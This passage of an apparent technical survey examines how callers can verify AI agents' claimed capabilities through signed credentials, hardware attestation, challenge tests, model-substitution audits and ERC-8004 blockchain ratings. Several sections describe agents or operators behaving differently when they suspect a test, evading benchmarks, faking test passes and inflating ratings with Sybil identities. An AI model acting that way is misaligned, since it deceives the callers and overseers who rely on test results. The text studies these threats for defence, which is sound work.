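A signature still helps the planner, because an outsider can't easily pose as a well-known legal software firm and the operator can't easily deny publishing the claim. A false claim can therefore do more harm to a firm with a good reputation if it is signed than if it is anonymous. But an operator with no reputation can register another domain and start again.

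### Credentials that cover capability

With a verifiable credential, a third party (the issuer) signs a claim about an agent, so the claim no longer comes from the agent's provider. The agent shows the credential to callers. The caller checks the issuer's signature, and confirms that the credential is still in force and belongs to the agent presenting it. For the last check, the caller can ask the agent to sign a random number, which an impostor with a copied credential can't do.

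*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) would let companies, industry consortiums or certification bodies issue AgentFacts credentials, with each "trust zone" setting its own rules. It doesn't prescribe how to examine an agent. One issuer might test the summariser on 400 clauses while another accepts the operator's word, and both could produce valid credentials. A caller can protect itself only by choosing which issuers to accept.

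Raskar and colleagues' figures are about speed and size, such as index records of at most 120 bytes and revocation in under a second. Credentials can expire within five minutes to make fast revocation possible. An unexpired credential shows the planner that the issuer stood by its claim in the last few minutes, but not that the issuer has tested the agent recently, because the issuer may keep re-signing a test result from March.

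*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the examination more specifically. The issuer sends test queries to every tool the agent says it can use, then runs a standard benchmark suited to the agent's field. The credential records the benchmark's name and version, the score and a link to the full report, which is much of what Mittal wants a description to contain.

The sample credential also shows that a general score can be of little use in choosing an agent for a specific task. It gives the agent 0.785 on AgentBench, the average of 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a web shop, 0.68 for operating-system tasks and 0.89 for lateral thinking. None of these scores would help the planner choose a summariser. In the prototype, the issuer simply fills in a stored template with the agent's identifier and signs it. In the experiments, registering an identifier cost about $0.88,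 and the checks between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs at once. The experiments didn't measure whether agents with higher scores did better work.

#### InterSAGE

In InterSAGE, published in August 2026, "capability" mostly means permission. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, have the author of a skill sign a manifest that lists the permissions the skill needs and what it enables an agent to do. The operator of an outside tool signs a similar manifest. A caller then makes four checks:

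- A recognised author or tool operator signed the manifest.
- The manifest names this particular agent.
- The permissions it needs are within the agent's limit.
- It has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.

If P is the set of permissions that the skill needs and S<sub>max</sub> is the set that the agent may ever use, the third check is

P ⊆ S<sub>max</sub>.

A summariser whose skill needs network access would fail if its limit allowed only reading files. Shi and colleagues found a PDF converter that uploaded documents although it was described as working locally. The upload would fail if the system running the converter enforced a limit that excluded network access.

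But the scheme can't detect when a summariser swaps the parties. Labels such as "legal-review" are separate tags that help callers search, and Zou and colleagues state that they play no part in enforcement. They also write that an agent "cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess". This is too strong, because the checks can show that an agent holds a signed package and has permission to use it, but nobody tests how well it does the task. Zou and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that InterSAGE secures identity and authorisation limits, "not cognitive correctness". They also don't measure speed, and leave performance benchmarks to later publications.

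#### TessIndex

TessIndex, also from August 2026, does make an agent perform a task before marking the agent as verified. The agent's creator chooses checks, called predicates, from a shared library. The agent then carries out a dummy task inside protected hardware, which produces a receipt of what happened. Verifiers check the receipt against the predicates. If they agree that it passes, the system stores the proof on a blockchain.

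How much this proves depends on the predicates. Goenka and colleagues give a sample record with three predicates, two of which, judging by their names, seem to check a payment connection and whether a service responds. The cheap summariser could pass both. A stricter predicate could include the correct answer for a clause, but the creator has a reason not to choose it. Using many verifiers doesn't solve this, because they can all correctly agree that the agent passed an easy check. Even under the stricter predicate, a summariser that is right 55% of the time would have a 55% chance of passing a single task.

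Goenka and colleagues define "Verified" to mean that an agent can produce verifiable outputs for its declared type of task. This is weaker than saying its outputs are usually right. They haven't measured how well the system works, and leave its speed and its resistance to fake capability claims to future work.

### Which model is running?

The protected hardware in TessIndex is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. In a process called hardware attestation, the processor hashes the software loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A caller that knows the expected hash can then tell whether the expected software is running.

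Suppose an evaluator tested the summariser on a good model and recorded a hash of its code, prompts and model weights. If the operator switches to the cheap model, the hash changes, and the planner can find out before it sends the contract. Checking the card's signature would not reveal the switch. Attestation therefore keeps test results useful for longer, because last month's result still describes the software if the hash hasn't changed.

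However, the hash covers only what is inside the protected area. Many agents send their prompts to a model that another company hosts. Attestation can then show that the agent's code is unchanged, but not which model the other company runs. TessIndex can add receipts from a notary service that record which outside host and address the agent contacted. The receipts wouldn't reveal a change of model behind the same address, so the company hosting the model would need to provide an attestation too.

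Xu and colleagues' issuer instead identifies the model from its writing. Some models can leave a watermark, a hidden pattern in their text that public software can detect. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and checks the answer for the claimed model's watermark. This needs no special hardware, but it works only with watermarked models, and an operator can cheat by forwarding the issuer's prompt to the claimed model while using a cheaper one for customers.

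Neither method measures how well a model does a task. If the summariser's operator states that it uses the cheap model, attestation will confirm this, and the summaries will still mix up the parties. The planner also needs evidence of how well that model, with those prompts, handles indemnification clauses.

### Why trust the issuer?

All these schemes require the caller to trust someone. Xu and colleagues assume in their security proof that issuers do their job correctly. Zou and colleagues assume that the central registry is honest and its main key is safe. With hardware attestation, the caller has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the keys from the chip. Issuers may also earn their fees from the providers they examine, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

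Raskar and colleagues let callers require at least two independent audits. A second audit helps most when the auditors tend not to make the same mistakes. If each auditor wrongly passes one bad summariser in ten and their errors are unrelated, only one bad summariser in a hundred will pass both audits. But if both auditors use the same public test, a summariser that does well on it by luck or special preparation will probably pass both.

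The reproducible transcripts in Mittal's Trust Layer would make issuers easier to check. Each attestation would name its public benchmark and random seed, and would go into a public log from which entries can't be deleted.

His precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, introduced because attackers had compromised some of the authorities that issue them. The comparison is helpful but makes his proposal look better than it is. A domain owner can look through the log and spot a certificate it never requested, but detecting an inflated score for clause summaries requires someone to pay to run the test again.

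The bond in Mittal's proposal deters cheating only if it is large enough. Let B be its size, q the chance that a rerun exposes the evaluator, and b what a provider offers for a better score. If the evaluator cares only about money, it has no reason to cheat when

qB > b.

If the bribe is $1,000 and reruns would expose one inflated score in 50, the bond has to be over $50,000. Small evaluators might not be able to afford that for every agent they test. Mittal proposes paying the lost bond to a caller harmed by the false score, which gives callers a reason to request reruns. But a planner that never learns its summary was wrong won't request one.

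Callers can also compare an evaluator's scores with their own results. If a summariser has a certified success rate of 92% but gets four of the planner's first ten summaries wrong, the planner should doubt the certificate, because an agent with that success rate would get four or more out of ten wrong less than 1% of the time. But this works only if the planner can tell which summaries are wrong, and it doesn't protect the planner during the first few contracts, so collusion can still be profitable for a while.

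A biased choice of tests is harder to expose, because every published number can be true. Imagine a summariser that is right on 98% of one-way clauses, where one party protects the other, but on only 50% of mutual clauses, where each protects the other. On a test with nine one-way clauses for every mutual one, it scores about 93%, and anyone who reruns the test will get about the same result. If half of the clauses in the planner's contracts are mutual, it will be right only 74% of the time. A careful caller could notice the imbalance from a published list of the test clauses, but would have to know that mutual clauses are harder for this agent.

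Reruns can also be inconclusive. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and a fixed seed helps only if the model's host supports one and hasn't changed the model. On a test of 400 clauses, two honest runs of an agent that is right 91% of the time could differ by up to about four percentage points by chance, so an evaluator could add two or three points to a score without much risk of a rerun exposing it. Attestation would at least show whether both runs used the same software.

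Evaluators have to keep some tests' clauses and answers secret so that providers can't prepare their agents for them, but then outsiders can't repeat the tests. Other work, such as negotiating a lease with a real landlord, can't be repeated under the same conditions. Mittal accepts that when a test isn't easy to repeat, an attestation is close to being just the evaluator's word, and the caller again has to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

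## Can a capability be tested before it is relied on?

A caller that trusts no issuer of credentials has to test providers itself. A handful of tasks is enough to rule out most very bad providers. Telling a good provider from a fairly good one takes more than a hundred tasks, and the result may stop applying when the operator changes the model.

### Who runs the test and who pays?

| Test | Who pays | Who can reuse the result |
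|---|---|---|
| Challenge task | The caller | Usually only that caller |
| Registry trial | The registry, and the provider that prepares for it | Everyone who uses the registry |
| Published benchmark score | Whoever runs the benchmark | Anyone |

The planner might send, as a challenge task, a clause from an old contract that a lawyer has already reviewed. Mittal estimates that challenges add at most one call for each new pairing of provider and task. One call is too few, because a summariser that is right 55% of the time has a 55% chance of passing a single challenge.

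A registry can test a provider once, before listing it. OpenAI reviews plugins, which can include MCP servers, before they enter its directory for ChatGPT and Codex. Alpic's *Why your ChatGPT app is getting rejected* says developers must submit test prompts with expected results, and reviewers run the prompts word for word. Manufact, another company that advises developers, says the form requires five positive and three negative test cases.

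This shows that an app can do what its developer says, but the developer can pick requests that the app handles well. The operator of the cheap summariser would need to try only about nine clauses to find five that it gets right. The dummy task in Goenka and colleagues' TessIndex has a similar weakness, because the agent's creator chooses the checks.

Sometimes an outside company has its own reason to pay for a benchmark. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, which other companies also host, and poor hosting makes the models look bad. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot's test, which sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* promises a public leaderboard of the results, which anyone choosing a host could use for free.

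A bad score on such a test doesn't prove that a host is cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for hosting models, and match the record of Moonshot's service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. The first results were so poor that the post calls them "broken".

### How many tasks does a test need?

If a provider is right with probability p on each task and its errors are independent, it passes n tasks in a row with probability p<sup>n</sup>. In Mittal's example, a bad summariser is right 55% of the time and a good one 92%. The bad one passes five challenges with probability 0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05, and the good one with probability 0.92<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.66. Demanding a perfect score therefore rejects a third of the good summarisers. The table shows the chance of passing under other rules, and adds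 a summariser that is right 85% of the time:

| Correct answers required | Right 55% of the time | Right 85% | Right 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5% | 44% | 66% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 84% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 10% | 82% | 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 2% | 83% | 98% |
| 123 of 136 | Almost 0% | 4% | 80% |

A test of twenty tasks separates the 55% summariser from the 92% one very well, but the 85% summariser usually passes too. This may be one reason a few trial tasks barely changed the rankings in AgentSearchBench.

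The last row comes from a standard formula. Suppose the planner wants a provider that is right 85% of the time (p<sub>0</sub>) to pass at most 5% of the time, and one that is right 92% of the time (p<sub>1</sub>) to pass 80% of the time. The number of tasks it needs is about

n = [(1.645√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)]² ≈ 136.

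The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This calculation compares one provider with a fixed standard. Comparing two providers on separate sets of clauses would take about 250 clauses per provider.

High reliability is even harder to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a provider is right at least 99% of the time, a caller needs 299 correct answers in a row, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99<sup>n</sup> is below 0.05. A less reliable provider would therefore complete the run less than 5% of the time. Many excellent providers would also fail, since even one that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance of completing it.

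Suppose the planner has a single contract with five indemnification clauses, and half the available summarisers are good and half are bad. If it picks one at random, the expected number of correct summaries is 3.7. It could instead test summarisers until one gets five challenges right, dropping each at its first mistake. This takes about nine challenge calls on average and raises the expected number of correct summaries to 4.5.

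The calls may be cheap, but someone has to provide five test clauses and reliable answers for them. A lawyer who can write those answers could read the five clauses in the real contract in about the same time. For one small job, the planner should set its own test only if it already has suitable clauses from earlier work. Otherwise it's better off using someone else's test result or having the lawyer check the summaries. With 500 contracts to process, the same five answers would cost very little per contract, and even a test of 136 clauses could be worthwhile.

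### Does the test resemble the job?

Two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found signs that a reseller was answering requests for GPT-4o-mini with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they tested the two models directly, Qwen scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini 44.6% on difficult science questions, but 3.3% and 14.4% on competition mathematics. A caller that used only the science questions would have concluded that the models were about equally good.

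The best remedy is to draw challenges from the caller's own past work, matching the mix of tasks it expects to delegate. The planner would test the provider on clauses of the same types and lengths as those it expects to send, and would place them in whole contracts if it plans to send whole contracts. But those contracts may be confidential, and the planner doesn't yet trust the provider. Replacing the names and amounts helps, though unusual terms can still identify a deal.

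### Leaked answers and recognised tests

A model's score on a public test partly measures memory if the test's questions and answers end up in its training data. If the bad summariser had memorised the answers to 80% of a public set of clauses, it would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 91% on that set, while still being right only 55% of the time on new contracts. Lin, Wan and colleagues avoided large public benchmarks in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), partly because of this risk and partly because running them is expensive.

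A test can be kept secret from a provider only until the provider takes it. In *aCAPTCHA* (2026), an agent instead checks whether it is dealing with another capable agent by writing a new passage with questions for each session. The instructions for writing the passages can be public because they don't reveal the next answer. These challenges only test whether the other side can read and reason like an agent. Any competent agent should pass, so the challenges wouldn't help the planner rank summarisers.

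The planner could apply the same idea to contracts by swapping the parties throughout an old clause. A summariser that has memorised the original answer will then give the wrong answer. Generating new clauses gives more variety, but the model that writes them can make mistakes, and artificial clauses may be easier to summarise than those lawyers have negotiated.

A provider can also cheat by behaving differently when it suspects a test. The operator of the summariser could answer suspected challenges with an expensive model and everything else with the cheap one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that performs well in a sandbox may behave differently in production, where its incentives have changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, included benchmark evasion among the attacks in their comparison of methods for auditing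 resellers of AI models.

Challenges are especially easy to recognise when they are the first thing a new customer sends. A caller can make them harder to recognise by wording them like ordinary jobs and continuing to mix them in with real work. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit whose questions the auditor can keep replacing. In each of four other question formats, the audit caught every substituted model tested and raised no false alarms. But it offers no protection against a provider that recognises every question, and neither does any other test that depends on looking like normal work.

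### What if the answer is expensive to check?

A program can check a sum or a booking reference instantly. Judging a summary of a contract may take a lawyer, and some work, such as advice on whether to sign, has no single right answer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests handing such judgements to a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel. Mittal concedes that where nobody can build a credible challenge, a protocol may be unable to solve the lemons problem.

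A language model is a cheap grader, but its mistakes make a test less informative. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on one answer in ten, whether the answer is good or bad. A provider that is right 92% of the time will then appear to be right 83.6% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time will appear to be right 78% of the time. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6, and the number of tasks needed to tell the providers apart rises from 136 to about 315. More tasks won't help if the grader and the provider misinterpret mutual indemnities in the same way, because the grader will pass the very answers that the planner most needs to catch.

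Asking for an answer that is easier to check often helps. The planner could require the summariser to name the two parties and quote the sentence that creates the duty. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the contract, and a reader then has to judge one sentence instead of searching 40 pages.

### Has the model changed since the test?

A test result can become outdated without any visible change to the provider. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, changes to the MCP server of a plugin in OpenAI's directory take effect automatically, and eligible updates go live after automated checks. A caller may therefore be using a version that no human reviewer has tried.

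Some companies also don't serve the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They compared 24 offerings from three of these services with the official models, using a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. Eleven of the 24 (46%) failed this test. Two of the services appeared to answer requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In cases where the researchers knew which model was being served, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors can't explain most of the failures.

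Lin and colleagues examined ten commercial gateways that sell access to many companies' models. Their classifier recognised 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97%. Both studies looked at services at one point in time, and those services had an obvious opportunity to cheat, so the rates shouldn't be applied to providers in general.

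Hardware attestation can reveal a change of model, but only if the provider cooperates. Researchers have also developed several ways to detect such a change from the outside.

Fang and colleagues test a service by asking about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even if the answer is wrong, while other models answer differently. The auditor collects answers from the official service, measures how often that service contradicts itself, and checks whether the suspect service disagrees with those answers significantly more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, disagreed with its own earlier answers on 1.3% of the questions, while one reseller's version disagreed on 43.8%.

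Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, identify a model by which tool it calls when offered several that do the same job, such as three that create a calendar entry. They record its choice 50 times for each of 20 jobs, then compare the resulting profile with the genuine model's.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising a service's text is to the model it claims to run. For each response, they compute

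z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²),

where s<sub>t</sub> is how improbable the claimed model finds the word or word fragment at position t (on a logarithmic scale), H<sub>t</sub> is the value it would expect there, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance. An honest host may use settings that make all of its text a little more or less predictable, so they first adjust for any shift that affects the whole batch. They then count the responses with z above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

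| Method | Substitutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 |
| Choice of tools (Wang and colleagues) | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36 |
| Surprising text (Mei and colleagues) | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services |

The last row covers a much harder problem. In the first two, the suspect service used a substitute model for every request, while Mei and colleagues replaced only 10% of the answers and limited the test to 200 requests. Their method almost always caught a substitute from another model family. But it rarely detected one version of the claimed model's previous release, catching it at most 7% of the time on long responses, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. Fang and colleagues' method also weakens when substitution is partial. With two rounds of questions, it caught substitution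 95% of the time only once the share of diverted requests reached 22–55% for a model of similar class, or 15–34% for a budget model.

Tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider that adds its own instructions to each request, as most agents do. When such instructions were present, Wang and colleagues' method raised false alarms in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two older methods that compare text. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, Mei and colleagues' method flagged a service that openly adds instructions.

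These audits are cheap. Fang and colleagues paid at most $0.67 for one, not counting the cost of preparing the questions, and Mei and colleagues paid under $0.16 in access fees. But every audit needs a genuine reference, either the official service or, for Mei and colleagues' method, the model's weights, which companies don't publish for closed models. The audits also need fairly unrestricted access to the suspect model. The planner can't easily ask a clause summariser about obscure facts, offer it a choice of calendar tools, or find out from its Agent Card which model it is supposed to use. The summariser's operator is better placed to run an audit, and has good reason to, since its own supplier may be the one cutting costs.

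Fang and colleagues audited 28 offerings on six resale platforms and flagged seven. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the seller substituted another model. A low price was a useful warning sign. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a lower and a higher price, and the audit flagged the cheaper version on five of them but the more expensive version on only one.

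Even the right model can give bad results. Zhang and colleagues' tool correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three shadow APIs, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through those APIs, compared with 84% through the official service. The researchers couldn't establish why. A caller should therefore repeat its own challenges as well as check the model's identity. Suppose the planner sends five new challenges each month and raises an alarm if fewer than four answers are correct. If accuracy drops from 92% to 55%, the chance of an alarm in the first month is about 74%. If accuracy stays at 92%, a false alarm will occur about once every 18 months.

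Repeating challenges is much less effective against partial substitution. If the operator sends one request in ten to the bad model, the success rate falls only from 92% to 88.3%. Detecting that would take about 375 challenges with known answers, compared with Mei and colleagues' 200 requests, which need none. But such a small drop does the planner less harm.

### Checking each result instead

A caller can also accept work from an untested provider and check each result when it arrives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this as feasible when the caller has the ability, tools and authority to judge the result, and the task leaves little room for opinion. It suggests holding the payment in escrow until the result passes the check. According to *DelegateEval* (2026), whoever splits up a job should decide beforehand how to show that each part is complete.

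Software is well suited to testing before use, because a caller can write tests before the code exists. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes one person's system for having agents write code. The system runs such tests on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, so the agent can't edit them or fake a pass. The machine then signs a receipt that ties the result to one exact version of the code.

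How far this replaces an advance test depends on how many errors the check catches. The table shows the share of accepted summaries that are wrong, assuming that the check never rejects a correct one:

| Errors the check catches | Provider right 55% of the time | Provider right 92% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 8% |
| Half | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.9% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If the check catches every error, the choice of provider affects only cost and delay. If each new attempt is independent, the bad summariser needs 1.8 attempts per correct summary and the good one needs 1.1. Ignoring the cost of checking, the bad one is cheaper overall if it charges less than 60% of the good one's price per attempt. If the check catches only half of the errors, the planner still needs to know which summariser it has.

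An advance test is therefore unnecessary when the check takes little effort and is nearly perfect, there is time for another attempt, and a failed attempt does no harm. A small coding task with good tests often meets all three conditions. The contract review doesn't, because quotations make it easier to check the clauses the summariser reports but not to notice one it left out. A search for words such as "indemnify" and "hold harmless" would find some of the missing clauses, but not those that use other wording.

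Checking is also more complicated when the provider subcontracts work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the planner check the provider's own work and use a signed statement to check that the provider verified its subcontractor's work. The statement shows that the subcontractor vouches for its part, but the planner still depends on how carefully the provider checked that part.

Checking the work on delivery also doesn't protect the planner from what a provider does during the job. The planner can reject a bad summary and withhold payment, but the provider will already have a copy of the confidential contract.

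## Do track records and ratings settle the matter?

Unlike a test, a track record doesn't require anyone to prepare tasks, because it comes from work that callers have already paid for. If 100 planners have sent contracts to the same summariser, the next planner could learn from their results without writing any test clauses. A reputation system collects such results and turns them into a score. The largest open reputation system for agents so far has gathered many ratings, but few that a caller could rely on.

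### From results to a score

The simplest score is the share of successes, but it ranks a provider with one success in one trial above a provider with 92 in 100. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With s successes in n trials, this gives

score = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

| Record | Share of successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | None | 50% |
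| 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 83% |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 91% |

The score is the chance that the next task succeeds, if every success rate was equally likely before the first result. It also assumes that the tasks are alike, the provider stays the same and every recorded result is true.

Since raters can lie, some systems weight each rating by the rater's own standing. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust, the best-known example, for file-sharing networks in 2003. Each participant i divides one unit of trust among the others according to its good and bad experiences with them. If c<sub>ij</sub> is the share that i gives to j, the standing of j is

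t<sub>j</sub> = (1 − a) Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>t<sub>i</sub> + ap<sub>j</sub>.

The sum gives more weight to raters with high standing. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for participants chosen in advance, and p<sub>j</sub> is j's share of that fraction. Because the standings depend on one another, the software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

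Suppose that a is 0.2 and a cheat runs 1,000 Sybil identities (false identities controlled by one party) that rate only one another. If no outsider trusts them, their standing is zero. If an honest agent with a standing of 0.1 mistakenly gives them a tenth of its trust, their total standing T satisfies T = 0.8(0.01 + T), so T = 0.04 regardless of how many identities the cheat runs.

Mittal wants reputation to spread through his Trust Layer in a similar way. One weakness is that EigenTrust uses a single number for both how well an agent works and how well it rates others, so a summariser that does good work gets more influence as a rater even if it judges other agents' summaries poorly.

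### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can quietly alter. Its contracts went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. The standard has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. The clause summariser's operator and the planner would use them like this:

1. The operator registers the agent. The Identity Registry issues a numbered token that points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services, such as an A2A agent or an MCP server.
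2. The planner reads the file and asks the Reputation Registry for the agent's average rating. It has to state which reviewers to include.
3. The planner calls the summariser outside the blockchain. It may pay through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments.
4. The planner posts a rating, which consists of a number, two tags for what the number measures and an optional link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators, but accepts them from anyone else.
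5. The planner can later revoke the rating, which marks it without deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply.
6. The operator can ask a validator to check a piece of work. The validator gets the input and output and posts a result to the Validation Registry. It might rerun the job with its own money at stake, for example.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. The contracts in use have dropped this step, so dissatisfied customers can leave ratings without the provider's permission, but so can people who have never used the agent. Another draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* kept the step but acknowledged that it only partly prevented spam, since false identities could still inflate a score. That draft also states that the protocol can't guarantee that advertised capabilities work, and leaves that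 to ratings and validation.

### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC), Base and Ethereum, from launch to 13 May 2026:

| | BSC | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 90,145 | 50,985 | 32,343 |
| With a valid registration file | 83.3% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
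| With a valid file that lists a service | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| Ratings | 29,444 | 122,798 | 3,058 |
| Reviewers | 76 | 3,073 | 618 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 59.2% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 77.9% | 86.8% | 15.8% |

BSC's 83.3% is less impressive than it looks because a single description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC, and few of BSC's valid files list a service that a caller could use. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. The share of working agents may be even lower than the figure in the third row, because the researchers checked whether a file listed a service, not whether the service responded.

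They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three blockchains, so callers had ratings but not the standard's independent checks, which are meant for high-stakes work.

The ratings use different scales. Depending on the tag, a number can be a score out of 100, a yes or no, a response time or revenue in dollars. Even under the tag "review", some reviewers on Ethereum apparently rated out of 5 and others out of 100. A website that displays scores has to decide which numbers to count. Quicknode's site, for example, counts only values from 0 to 100 with certain tags, so a site with other rules could show a different score for the same agent.

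A plain average is also easy to manipulate. If n ratings average m, one new rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 0–100 prevents this attack, but most agents have so few ratings that it hardly matters. For tags that work like scores, one extra rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent to 90. It cost about 5.5 cents in fees on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

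The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and relies on callers to pick reviewers they trust. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the systems callers would need to identify those reviewers don't exist yet.

To find likely Sybils, the researchers traced which wallet first sent each reviewer the currency needed for fees, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This method could wrongly link strangers who use the same exchange, and it misses a cheat who funds each wallet from a different source. Still, some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, 80 wallets funded by the same source each gave ten ratings of 100, and 79 of them then became inactive.

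Not all of the flagged ratings look like self-promotion. On BSC, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total, but their most common score was 70. Among BSC agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the score by a median of 9.1 points. Some may come from automated services that score every agent they find. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points. In either case, ratings from several wallets with one owner are not independent opinions.

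Later counts are larger. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains on 3 August, though only 5.4% of those identities listed an MCP service. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reported over 550,000 identities by October. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Jin and colleagues' totals for Base and Ethereum are lower than the May totals, which suggests that the sources count differently.

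### Deposits, expiry dates and payment-backed ratings

Even honest ratings can mislead a caller. Designers have proposed three main remedies: deposits that providers lose if someone shows their work was bad, expiry dates for ratings, and a rule that ratings count only if the rater paid the provider.

| Problem | Deposit | Expiry date | Payment-backed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider rates itself | Helps if every identity needs one | Forces the provider to renew its fake ratings | Add a cost, which may be small |
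| A newcomer has no record | Can stand in for a record | No help | Make the first rating harder to get |
| The model changes | Helps only if someone proves the errors | Limits how long old results count | No help |
| Callers don't notice errors | No help | No help | No help |
| A provider earns its score on easy tasks | Helps if it grows with the job | Little help | Help if larger payments count for more |

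A provider that rates itself can also pay itself and lose only the fees. At a fee of 5%, 100 fake purchases of a dollar each would cost $5. ERC-8004 makes cheating easier still because the registry doesn't check the proof of payment. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence.

A better system would verify the payment and consider who made it. *Anduin* (2026) bases a buyer's view of a provider on payments by "co-users", other buyers connected to the same providers. To influence that view, a fake customer would first have to buy from a provider that the buyer also uses.

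AgentValve limits losses instead of estimating quality. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to some of the others. A payment goes through only if a chain of these links, with enough unused trust, connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees it, while bad feedback uses it up. If honest agents extend a total of $20 to a cheat's identities, they can't have more than $20 at risk with the cheat, no matter how many identities it adds. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities.

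This protection costs about 4 to 21 cents per payment. According to Jin and colleagues, the average x402 payment on Base is 5.5 cents, so the protection could cost more than a typical purchase.

Laplace's rule gives newcomers a score of 50%, so a provider that is right 40% of the time can improve its score by dropping its name and starting again. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines how easily replaced identities weaken reputation, and how financial penalties can restore the incentive to behave well. A system could instead start newcomers at 20% by adding four imaginary failures instead of one, but honest newcomers would struggle to get work. AgentValve lets a new provider pay a fee for its first link, which a cheat would have to pay again under each new name, but fees favour providers with money. Callers can also help newcomers by giving them small jobs whose results are easy to check.

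An agent's score may reflect a model it no longer uses. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model behind it. Suppose the summariser has been right 92 times out of 100 when its operator switches to a model that is right 55% of the time. After 20 more tasks, 11 of them correct, its score under Laplace's rule is still 85%. If only the last 20 results count, the score is 55%, but a score based on so few results is less precise.

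The time limit on evidence in Mittal's Trust Layer works even if the operator doesn't disclose the switch. It would also help with another problem in ERC-8004, where an owner can transfer an agent's token. The ratings stay attached to the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation they didn't earn.

None of the three remedies helps when callers can't recognise a wrong answer. If a provider is right with probability r and callers notice a share v of its errors, the share of good ratings is

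1 − (1 − r)v.

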